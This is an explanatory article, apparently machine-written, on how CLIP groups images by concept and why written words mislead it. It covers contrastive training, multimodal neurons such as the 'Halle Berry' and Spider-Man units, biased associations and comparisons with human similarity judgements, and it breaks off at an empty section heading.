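# How CLIP and similar vision-language models group images by concept, and how written words mislead them

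## How CLIP represents images and text

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a computer-vision model that the AI company OpenAI announced in January 2021. It learns from images paired with captions. After training, it turns any image or sentence into a list of numbers, and a simple comparison of an image's list with a sentence's list gives a score for how well the two match. People use CLIP to sort photographs into categories and to search image collections by typing a description, and many larger systems that caption or generate images include it. The name also refers to models that other groups have since trained the same way.

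In March 2021 OpenAI claimed that CLIP's highest layers organise images as "a loose semantic collection of ideas". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) provided the basis for this claim. It described multimodal neurons, single units of the network that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written text. OpenAI thought this organisation explained why CLIP can recognise objects in sketches, cartoons and statues as well as in ordinary photographs. The company also traced CLIP's weakness to typographic attacks, in which a handwritten label on an object makes the model misname it, to this organisation.

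Saying that a model "groups images by concept" could mean only that it places images of apples near images of pears. Showing that it reasons with the concept of an apple would take much more evidence. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what OpenAI trained CLIP to do.

### Two encoders and a matching task

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each outputs a vector, the embedding, and both kinds of embedding have the same number of entries, so that an image and a text can be compared directly. The measure of comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

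$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})=\frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{y}\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the cosine similarity equals the dot product.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-caption pairs, in batches of 32,768. Within a batch, the task is to work out which caption belongs to which image. A batch of that size allows about a billion combinations of image and caption, and only 32,768 of them are right. Training raises the cosine of the right combinations and lowers that of the wrong ones. As *Mind the Gap* (2022) sets it out, the loss (the quantity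 that training makes as small as possible) is the average of two halves. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine between image $i$ and caption $j$, divided by a number $\tau$. The image-to-text half is then

$$L_{\text{image}}=-\frac{\log p_1+\log p_2+\dots+\log p_N}{N},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{e^{s_{i1}}+e^{s_{i2}}+\dots+e^{s_{iN}}}$$

The formula for $p_i$ is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Here, $p_i$ is the probability that image $i$ goes with its own caption rather than any other caption in the batch. If that probability is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the image adds nothing to the loss. Smaller probabilities add more. The text-to-image half of the loss is the same sum with images and captions swapped, so it uses the probability that each caption goes with its own image. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the softmax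 favours the highest score. CLIP learned $\tau$ during training, and its final value was 1/100, which multiplies every cosine by 100.

The loss contains no categories. If a batch contains two photographs of apples, the caption of one counts as a wrong answer for the other. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains why grouping should still arise indirectly. Each image has to lie close to its caption, so images with similar captions should end up with similar embeddings. Which images CLIP places close together therefore depends on how people caption them.

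CLIP's training loss never compares two images with each other. *Cross the Gap* (2025) shows that, as a result, CLIP's similarities between images are less reliable than its training on image-text pairs would suggest. This is partly because image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space. Fine-tuning a CLIP model at a temperature of 1 closed the distance between the regions and made the image-to-image comparisons better aligned, although higher temperatures generally hurt performance on other tasks. The unreliability of these comparisons matters for any experiment that measures how close two photographs are in the shared space.

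### Classifying without training on the classes

CLIP usually classifies images zero-shot, meaning without labelled examples of the classes. The user writes a prompt for each candidate class, typically "A photo of a" followed by the class name. The text encoder embeds the prompts, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the predicted class is the one whose prompt embedding is closest to the image embedding.

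Suppose the picture shows an apple and the candidates are apple, pear and iPod. The cosines below are invented.

| Prompt | Cosine | Multiplied by 100 | Probability after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of an apple. | 0.28 | 28 | 95.2% |
| A photo of a pear. | 0.25 | 25 | 4.7% |
| A photo of an iPod. | 0.20 | 20 | 0.03% |

The figure for apple comes from

$$\frac{e^{28}}{e^{28}+e^{25}+e^{20}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-3}+e^{-8}}\approx 0.952$$

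A cosine of 0.28 is typical for an image-text pair, though it may look like a poor match. *Modest-Align* (2025) used CLIP to score the pairs in four datasets and found that the scores, which are cosines multiplied by 100, concentrated around 30, or a cosine of about 0.3.

The multiplication turns small differences between cosines into large differences between probabilities. Without it, the same three cosines would give probabilities between 32 and 35 per cent. If something in the picture raised the cosine for pear from 0.25 to 0.30, pear would win with 88 per cent. The percentages also depend on the list of prompts. A photograph of a shoe, given these three prompts, would still have its 100 per cent divided among apple, pear and iPod. So 95 per cent for apple means that apple fits much better than the other two prompts, and a different list could change the figure for the same image.

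Radford and colleagues used this method to reach 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without training on any of its 1.3 million labelled images. ResNet-50, an older network trained on those labels, is about as accurate.

### Layers, the class token and attention heads

OpenAI's claim concerns the "highest layers", the last ones before the output. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The image encoder Goh and colleagues examined was a large convolutional network, a design in which early layers combine information from neighbouring pixels. Much of the later research on CLIP uses a different design, the vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced for image recognition.

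A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a vector and adds information about the patch's position. It then puts an extra vector in front, called the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. All 197 vectors pass through the layers together, and the final state of the class token becomes the image embedding.

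Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over all the positions and adds up their contents using those weights. The second part is a small network that processes each position separately. Only the attention heads can carry information from a patch to the class token, so everything CLIP's image embedding contains about a face or a word in the picture came through them. The base vision transformer has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all, and the large one has 24 layers with 16 heads each. Every part adds its output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so researchers can switch off a single head, which is called ablation, and see what the model loses.

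### What a linear probe can and cannot show

Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what a given layer contains. They freeze the network, feed it labelled images, record the output $\mathbf{h}$ of one layer, and train a simple classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b})$, to predict the labels from that output alone. The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which tested probes at many depths of a ResNet-50. The probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99 per cent of ImageNet pictures, the one after the first block of layers 94 per cent, and the one after the last block 31 per cent.

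Each layer uses only the previous layer's output, so deeper layers cannot hold more information about the picture than the pixels do. But a simple classifier, or probe, can identify the category more easily from deeper layers. A probe therefore measures whether information is accessible, and a low score does not prove that the information is missing.

A high probe score can overstate what the network has learned. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews such problems for language models. Some of the score may come from the probe itself, which can memorise its training examples. A common check is to shuffle the labels and see whether the probe still does well. Some may also come from the network's structure before any training. In one of Alain and Bengio's tests, on handwritten digits, random untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8 to 2 per cent.

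The more serious problem is that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so its success doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found. Belinkov cites an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, from a language model's internal states. Some properties that probes had read with high accuracy mattered little for predicting words. In another experiment he cites, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's internal states, which improved its handling of subject-verb agreement. Probes therefore sometimes find information the model uses, but confirming this requires intervening in the model.

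CLIP's embeddings contain information that goes unused when images are compared with text. Koishigarina and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained probes to identify which attribute belongs to which object, such as which of two objects is red. The probes could do this from either the image embedding or the text embedding, but the cosine similarity between the two embeddings did not reflect which attribute belonged to which object.

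### Models that learn without captions

If CLIP groups images by concept, the captions may not be the reason, since any network trained on enough images might do the same. Two families of vision models that learn from images alone serve as comparisons.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which trains a "student" network to give the same output as a "teacher" network when the two receive different crops of one image. The teacher gets only large crops and the student gets small ones as well, so the student has to produce from a fragment what the teacher produces from most of the picture. The teacher is a running average of the student's earlier versions. Two adjustments to the teacher's output stop both networks from giving the same output for every image. The successor, DINOv2, also hides some image patches from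 the student and trains it to match the teacher's output at those positions (*Two Global Crops Suffice*, 2026).

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a masked autoencoder, MAE, that learns a different task. Training removes about 75 per cent of an image's patches at random, and the model learns to reconstruct the missing pixels from the rest.

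DINO and MAE both learn a good deal about categories without any text. Caron and colleagues classified each ImageNet picture by a vote among the labels of the pictures with the most similar DINO outputs, and got 78.3 per cent right with a small model. This works only if DINO already places pictures of the same kind close together. A linear probe on a large MAE model reached 73.5 per cent, and retraining the whole network on the labels raised this to 84.9 per cent. Kaiming He and colleagues suggest that the last layers of such a model specialise in reconstructing pixels, which makes categories harder to identify from their outputs.

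Comparisons with CLIP are fair only if the models are similar in size and training data. Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, therefore tested versions of all three models with about a billion parameters each. These versions still differ in both their training task and whether they were trained with captions, so a gap between them is only suggestive.

### Words in the picture and words in the prompt

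Text can reach CLIP in two ways. A prompt goes to the text encoder as a string of characters, while writing in an image, such as a shop sign or a paper label, goes to the image encoder as pixels. In the example above, adding "A photo of an iPod." to the candidate prompts does not change the embedding of the apple picture. Sticking an "iPod" label on the apple changes the picture, and therefore the embedding that CLIP compares with every prompt.

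CLIP's image encoder learned to read, although OpenAI did not build a reading component into it. Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing this.

Reordering the words of a prompt tests the text encoder and how the model matches that encoder's output with images. Showing the model a picture of a word tests the image encoder. This doesn't require a prompt, because the picture can be compared with photographs instead. DINO and MAE have no text encoder, so words can only be shown to them as pictures.

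### Three questions about the grouping

OpenAI's phrase can refer to claims of very different strength. The weakest is that images of the same category lie close together. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) state a version of this as a condition on the embeddings. Two pictures of the same kind of object with different attributes, such as a red apple and a green one, should have a higher cosine similarity with each other than either has with a picture of something else. The model could meet this condition through shared shapes, backgrounds or caption words, and DINO's results suggest that language is not necessary.

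A model needs more than visual similarity to represent a written word and a picture of the thing in the same way, because the word "horse" looks nothing like a horse. Even so, it might connect the two only because they often occurred together in training, or it might respond to a rough impression of the letters. Karki and colleagues test for the latter by comparing "horse" with "house", which differs by one letter. If a picture of a horse matches both words equally well, the model is relying on how the words are spelled rather than what they mean.

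The strongest claim is that CLIP can combine concepts into relations. "Apple right of banana" and "banana right of apple" contain the same two objects, so a model that represents only which concepts are present would treat them alike. Kang and colleagues give a mathematical reason to doubt the claim. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that no space of unit vectors compared by cosine can represent both objects and spatial relations correctly, and they prove the same for negation and for matching attributes to objects. Of the three abilities, only this one would come close to reasoning with concepts, since association can produce the other two.

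## Neurons that respond to a photograph, a drawing and a written name

Goh and colleagues at OpenAI took the idea of a multimodal neuron from neuroscience. In 2005, researchers reported cells in the human brain that fired for both photographs of a famous person and the person's written name. Goh's team presented some of CLIP's neurons as the artificial counterpart of these cells.

### The "Halle Berry" neuron

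Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded the activity of neurons in eight patients with severe epilepsy (*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, 2005). Doctors had placed electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobes, a part of the brain important for memory, to find where the seizures started. Fine wires on the electrodes picked up the firing of single cells, or of a few neighbouring cells that the recording couldn't tell apart. The researchers counted each cell or group as one unit.

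The patients first looked at about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. If a picture made a unit fire, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of the same subject in a later session. In most sessions they showed written names too. They counted firing as a response only if it exceeded the unit's usual level by five standard deviations.

Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture. On average, these 132 responded to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures shown. Fifty-one responded to different pictures of the same subject. Eight responded to pictures of a subject and to its written name, but to no other name. The most famous unit, in one patient's hippocampus, fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. It did not fire for pictures of Catwoman that didn't show Berry.

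More recent recordings showed a larger share of such cells. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 86 of 314 units that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching written name.

Some of the units that Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded responded to two different people, so they did not conclude that the brain has one cell per person. They also had only about half an hour per session, and finding a picture that made a cell fire in so little time suggested that each cell responds to several things.

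### The Spider-Man neuron

In a convolutional network, a "neuron" is usually a filter that the network applies at every position in the image (Feucht and Bau, 2024, *Neuron Interpretation*). Its activation is high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Goh and colleagues focused on the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50.

Neuron 244 of that model responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, photographs of spiders, comic-book drawings of the character, and pictures of the word "spider". The team compared it with a person-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an older network. That neuron responds to faces in photographs, but not significantly to drawn faces or text.

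These neurons are all in the image encoder. Goh and colleagues set the text encoder aside because CLIP is trained to match images with their captions, so agreement between the two encoders would not have been surprising. They found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, and similar ones in an earlier version that learned to predict captions word by word instead of matching them with images. The neurons can therefore form without the matching task, although both versions learned from captions.

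The captions alone may explain the Spider-Man neuron. People are likely to write "spider" under both a photograph of a spider and a picture of the word. A neuron that responds to both therefore helps the encoder predict the caption, even if the neuron only detects two unrelated visual patterns.

### Finding out what a neuron responds to

Goh and colleagues used several methods to identify what a neuron responds to. Feature visualisation produces an artificial image. A computer starts from noise and changes the pixels step by step so that the neuron's activation rises. For a neuron with activation $h(\mathbf{x})$ on image $\mathbf{x}$, the basic version looks for

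$$\mathbf{x}^*=\arg\max_{\|\mathbf{x}\|=\rho} h(\mathbf{x})$$

where the fixed length $\rho$ stops the pixel values from growing without limit. If a neuron responds to several kinds of image, the result can be a meaningless mixture or show only one of them. The team therefore developed a version that steers the image towards a theme, such as faces, logos or text. They trained a linear probe on the network's lower layers to recognise the theme, then rewarded the artificial image for containing those of the theme's features that also raised the neuron's activation.

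The researchers also looked at which real images from a dataset, and which English words shown as pictures, activated each neuron most. Using these methods, they judged 50 randomly sampled neurons from the last convolutional layer and classed 76 per cent as interpretable, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 88 per cent. Another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense on its own, and 6 per cent remained unexplained.

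The interpretable neurons included ones for places, people, emotions, religions, art styles, holidays, brands, colours and counting. A yellow neuron responded to the colour and to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". A neuron can be interpretable without being multimodal, so the 76 per cent is not a count of multimodal neurons. But Gabriel Goh said in Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) that most neurons showed signs of responding across photographs, drawings and text. According to *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), Ghiasi and colleagues found similarly abstract CLIP features, which responded to death or to music in images that did not look alike.

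Later work gives reasons to be careful with both the artificial images and the real images that activate a neuron most strongly. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues added a small circuit to Inception v1 so that a unit responding to feathers in real photographs produced a doughnut in feature visualisation. Manipulating the whole last layer in this way lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. CLIP had not been manipulated, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that unmodified networks process feature visualisations largely along different paths from natural images.

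*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well people could predict a unit's behaviour. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. When the new images were the most extreme examples, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time across nine vision models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the two CLIP models tested, later layers were easier to interpret than early ones, a strong trend that most of the other models lacked. This fits OpenAI's emphasis on the highest layers.

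The researchers then chose test images at the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Participants did much worse on both of the retested models, one of which was a CLIP ResNet-50. Even after seeing the images that activated a unit most, they had a poor idea of how it responded to more ordinary ones.

### The Trump neuron at every level of activation

Goh and colleagues had anticipated this problem and examined a few neurons across their whole range of activation. They divided each neuron's range into equal bands and took the same number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, labelled more than 1,500 images for these studies.

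The team studied a neuron for Donald Trump in the most detail. He was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model. They labelled about 650 images for it, and more than 90 per cent of those with activations above 30 standard deviations from zero related to Trump. Such values would almost never occur in a normal distribution, but neuron activations have much thicker tails. A very strong response is therefore good evidence that a picture has to do with Trump. The figure doesn't measure how many pictures of Trump the neuron misses, because the team sampled images by activation, not by subject.

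In a second experiment, the team chose eleven public figures, searched for photographs of each giving a speech at a microphone, and measured the neuron's response. Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with Trump, activated it less than Trump did. In general, the response matched an informal judgment of how closely each person was associated with him. Images of Martin Luther King and rainbow flags pushed the activation at least four standard deviations below zero. The layer turns negative values into zero before passing them on, so the size of a negative response does not affect the embedding.

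Another neuron's weaker activations meant something different from its strong ones. It responded most strongly to the word "Ghana", and the team labelled more than 400 images for it. Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. The medium ones, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. The team suggested that any picture of a person gives weak evidence about a region, while a flag gives strong evidence but appears rarely. Someone who looked only at the top images would have called this a country neuron and missed most of what activates it.

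### Adding neurons together

CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron for each person. Goh and colleagues studied these combinations in two ways.

Researchers trained a linear probe to classify ImageNet pictures using only about three of the model's last-layer neurons per category. The correct category was among the probe's top five guesses for 56.4 per cent of the pictures. That is poor by modern standards, but far above the 0.5 per cent expected from five random guesses among 1,000 categories.

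The neurons that the probe relied on formed a rough hierarchy. The probe used bird neurons as evidence for bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, dog neurons for huskies and border collies, and string neurons for guitars, cellos and banjos. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database with a similar hierarchy, in which a Labrador is a canine, a canine is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. CLIP was never given this hierarchy in training. The two matched only approximately, and one group of neurons joined categories that had little in common except water. Like any linear probe, this one does not show how CLIP itself classifies a picture.

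The second method used CLIP's own comparison of images and prompts. If one ignores where things are in the picture, the score for an image and a prompt is approximately

$$\text{score}\approx\frac{\mathbf{x}_{\text{img}}^{\top}W\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{text}}}{\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{img}}\|\,\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{text}}\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_{\text{img}}$ lists the activations of the last-layer neurons, $\mathbf{x}_{\text{text}}$ is the embedding of the prompt, and $W$ is a fixed matrix. For a given prompt, $W\mathbf{x}_{\text{text}}$ gives each neuron a weight for how much it raises or lowers the score.

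Goh and colleagues calculated these weights for prompts such as "i am feeling jealous", with many different emotion words, and searched for the few neurons that best distinguished one emotion from the others. The results read like sums:

| Emotion in the prompt | Neurons that distinguish it |
|---|---|
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |
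| Inquisitive | question mark + shocked |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |

To check the approximation, the team gave the encoder a blank image and artificially increased the activation of the top neuron in each sum, which raised the score for the corresponding emotion word. Unlike a linear probe, this intervention shows that these neurons affect CLIP's output, but it tested only one neuron per emotion. The team had also manually removed neurons that respond to bigrams (pairs of adjacent letters or words), so the published sums are simpler than the ones originally calculated.

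The sums don't show that CLIP can reason about emotions. Jealousy usually concerns someone else's success, but "success + grumpy" doesn't specify whose, so a picture of a bad-tempered winner would activate the same two neurons.

### Words as pictures

Goh and colleagues also compared written words with each other. They made a picture of each word and recorded the image encoder's activations, $\mathbf{v}(w)$. They then subtracted the average over 10,000 English words:

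$$\mathbf{e}(w)=\mathbf{v}(w)-\bar{\mathbf{v}}$$

The result is an image-based word embedding. The subtraction matters because all the pictures show black letters on a white background, which makes their embeddings similar whatever the words are. Without it, the cosine similarity between "Terrorism" and "Muslim" was about 0.98.

The team compared the nearest neighbours of a few words with those from a language model that Collobert and colleagues had trained on text alone. The first five neighbours were as follows.

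| Word | Language model | CLIP's image encoder |
|---|---|---|
| France | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Italy, Greece | French, Francis, Paris, Les, Des |
| Jesus | God, Sati, Christ, Satan, Indra | Christ, God, Bible, Gods, Praise |
| Xbox | Amiga, Playstation, Msx, Ipod, Sega | Xbox, Gaming, Nintendo, Playstation, Console |

CLIP's neighbours are mostly related in meaning, like "Bible" and "Jesus" or "Nintendo" and "Xbox", which are spelled nothing alike. But spelling also seems to play a part. "Francis" has little to do with France except its first letters, and "Pairs", which is "Paris" with two letters swapped, and "Lightbox" appear further down the lists. CLIP places France among words that might appear in a picture of something French, while the language model places it among other countries.

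Some neurons in the last layer respond directly to spelling. One detects the ending "-ing", and its activation roughly follows the number of single-letter changes needed to turn a piece of text into "-ing". These neurons interfered with a well-known test of word embeddings, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give "queen". The sum worked in some cases, but only after the researchers masked the spelling neurons.

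Spelling can't explain all of these responses, though. A "positivity" neuron responded to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", which share few letters. The team found no such behaviour for words in non-Latin scripts. CLIP could recognise text as Arabic or Chinese, and the neuron for the corresponding region became active, but the meaning of the words made no difference.

### Harmful links, mixed neurons and a missing city

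CLIP's neurons also reproduce prejudices from its training data. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responded to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror" and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". The link also appeared in the image-based embeddings, where "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", higher than with any other word that didn't contain "terror". OpenAI reported an immigration neuron that responded to Latin America, and a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Among the emotion prompts, the one for "pressured" gave weight to a neuron for Asian culture, and the one for "confident" gave weight to a neuron for overweight people.

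In these cases, the neurons link things that people have linked, fairly or not, in images and captions, but other neurons join ideas that have no such connection. Goh and colleagues describe "conjoined" neurons, including one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another for actors and velociraptors. The subjects overlap superficially, here in their spelling, and the neuron then responds to each subject more broadly. The team could not rule out coincidence, since any two subjects can overlap in many ways. If the effect is real, spelling influences even neurons that otherwise seem to respond to meaning.

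CLIP recognises some things without having a dedicated neuron for them. OpenAI's researchers ran their own photographs through the model and noticed that it could often tell when a picture came from San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood. They looked for a San Francisco neuron but found none, and the city did not break down neatly into neurons for "California" and "city" either. They concluded that the information was probably spread over many neurons, as a direction in the space of activations or in some more complicated form.

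Even where a suitable neuron exists, it may not be the right unit to study. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) traces how the last-layer neurons of a larger CLIP ResNet affect the image embedding through the attention heads that follow them. If each neuron stood for one idea, it should always push the embedding in the same direction. But replacing each neuron's contribution with its single best-fitting direction lowered zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 70.7 to 66.9 per cent. Accuracy stayed at 70.7 per cent when each combination of a neuron and a head had its own direction.

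These combinations were often more specific than the neuron alone. For instance, one neuron responded to butterflies in general, but its path through one head responded most to clothing with butterflies on it. Dividing neurons this way reduced the mixing, but many combinations still responded to unrelated things.

### Topics or concepts

Neuroscientists sometimes call cells like the Halle Berry neuron "concept neurons", but Goh and colleagues thought this name might lead people to read too much into the artificial ones. They preferred to think of the artificial neurons as visual versions of topic features, which language models use to represent what a text is broadly about. A topic feature for Spider-Man would respond to anything likely to come up alongside him, including spiders. The weak responses to Pence, the links between religion and terrorism, and the emotion sums all fit this description.

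Neurons in the human brain, like those in CLIP, can respond to associated concepts. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a human neuron that fired for pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) show a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. They argue that such cells record links from a person's own experience, and that people can form new ones quickly. By their account, the hippocampus stores these arbitrary links, while ordered hierarchies of knowledge depend on the neocortex. CLIP's bird and dog neurons seem closer to these hierarchies, so the hippocampus is a doubtful model for them.

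*Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) gives the comparison some support at a coarser level. Brain scans cannot pick out single cells, so the researchers compared overall patterns of activity in the hippocampus with those in various networks. Models trained on both images and text matched the hippocampus more closely. A match between overall patterns doesn't show that any neuron in CLIP works like a particular cell.

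Researchers disagree about whether the human cells respond only to concepts. Based on recent recordings, some have proposed that some of the responses reflect shared visual features instead. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the experiment showed each picture only once and used a weak threshold for a response, two standard deviations, so many of the responses could be false positives. They add that the cells fired too late for visual processing.

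Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, has also become more sceptical. *What do neurons really want?* (Kreiman, 2019) describes a small vision network that he trained to sort photographs into six categories, such as Labradors, roses and sports cars. It classified 78 per cent of new pictures correctly and its outputs clustered by category, although nothing in its design represented meaning. Kreiman therefore wants researchers to rule out a purely visual explanation before they attribute meaning to a neuron.

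The responses to written names pass part of this test, since spiders and the letters of "spider" have no common shape that could explain them. But CLIP may still have learned the two patterns separately and joined them because both predict the same captions. Kreiman also expects a system that understands meaning to connect a lemon with a pineapple, and to place a tennis ball closer to a racquet than to a lemon, even though the ball looks more like the lemon. Testing this requires comparing many pictures with one another, not just listing the images that activate a single neuron.

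## Whether photographs are grouped as people group them

Kreiman's example of the tennis ball, the racquet and the lemon is about distances. Researchers can check a vision model's distances between photographs against the millions of similarity judgements that psychologists have collected from people. The standard method is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced to neuroscience in 2008.

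### How representational similarity analysis works

A CLIP embedding has hundreds of entries, while a person may give only a rating from 1 to 7. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) makes the two comparable by converting each into a set of dissimilarities, one for every pair of images.

Suppose a researcher runs four photographs, of a dog, a horse, a car and a lorry, through the model and records the output of one layer for each. The dissimilarity of two photographs is usually 1 minus the Pearson correlation between their outputs. This correlation is the cosine similarity of the two output vectors after subtracting each vector's average from its entries. The dissimilarities between all pairs form a representational dissimilarity matrix. The numbers in this example are invented.

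| | Dog | Horse | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Horse | 0.35 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Car | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Lorry | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

The lower half repeats the upper half, so only six numbers matter. The researcher builds a second matrix from people's ratings and ranks the six pairs in each matrix from most to least similar. Ranks are useful because ratings and correlations have different scales. Spearman's correlation $\rho$ then measures how well the two rankings agree. If $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks and there are no ties,

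$$\rho=1-\frac{6\,(d_1^2+d_2^2+\dots+d_6^2)}{6\,(6^2-1)}$$

The next table compares people with three imaginary models. Model A produced the matrix above. Model B groups by colour, so it puts the brown dog with the brown car and the white horse with the white lorry. Model C only separates animals from vehicles, so many of its pairs tie and share an average rank.

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
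|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and lorry | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Dog and horse | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Horse and lorry | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Horse and car | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Dog and car | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Dog and lorry | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Correlation with people | | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.83 |

Model C has learned only two labels but scores almost as well as Model A. A high RSA score can therefore come from category clusters alone.

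### CLIP and two networks of the same design

In *Language modulates vision*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used RSA to compare three networks built on the same ResNet-50 design but trained with different amounts of language. CLIP learned from pictures paired with sentences. The second network learned to sort ImageNet pictures into labelled categories. The third, MoCo v3, learned from ImageNet pictures without labels, by giving similar outputs to an image and an altered copy of it and different outputs to different images.

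The team compared 18 matching layers and found that the networks differed most in the final pooling layer, where the correlations between their matrices ranged from 0.43 to 0.63. They used only this layer for the comparisons with people, so the study does not show whether CLIP's match with people improves from layer to layer.

The human data covered three sets of images. Some people judged how similar the objects were, and others looked at the pictures in a brain scanner. For the fruits and vegetables, some people did both.

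| Images | Similarity judgements | Task in the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 95 animals and objects | 100 people rated pairs from 1 to 7 | 26 hearing people named the objects aloud, 32 deaf people named them in sign language |
| 14 fruits and vegetables | 36 people rated pairs from 1 to 7 | 33 people judged whether each was typically red |
| 720 objects from a collection called THINGS | 14,025 people picked the odd one out of three | 3 people watched for occasional artificial images |

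On average across the three sets, CLIP matched people's similarity judgements best, followed by the label-trained ResNet and then MoCo. The order was the same when the team counted only what each network explained about those judgements beyond the other two. The pairs that CLIP in particular treated as similar tended to be related in meaning, while the pairs particular to MoCo tended to look alike.

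Chen and colleagues compared the models with brain activity in small spheres throughout the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. They used partial correlations to remove whatever ResNet and MoCo explained, and CLIP still explained some of the activity in all four groups of participants.

This extra match was stronger in the left half of the brain, where most people process language. On a scale from −1 (entirely right) to 1 (entirely left), the average was 0.18 for the hearing participants who named objects, 0.34 for the deaf participants and 0.35 for those who judged colours. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were medium to large, at 0.48, 0.93 and 0.85. The published version, *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models* (2025), describes the advantage more cautiously, as one that "tended to be left-lateralized at the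 group level".

They also scanned 33 stroke patients looking at the fruits and vegetables. The more intact a patient's nerve fibres between the visual region and the left angular gyrus, a language area, the more closely the patient's brain activity matched CLIP (r = 0.41) and the less closely it matched MoCo (r = −0.50). The corresponding fibres on the right showed no such relationship.

The team describes this as a causal test, but strokes don't occur at random, and the overall statistical model was significant for only one of the six language areas they tested. The result suggests that people's visual brain activity resembles CLIP's partly because of language. It can't show that CLIP acquired its organisation from captions, because the study tested people.

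CLIP had also trained on far more pictures than the other two networks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that in an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, a CLIP-style model's advantage in matching brain activity shrank when its rival trained on the same dataset. Chen's team used the original models for the main comparison and added control analyses with matched training data.

### Picking the odd one out

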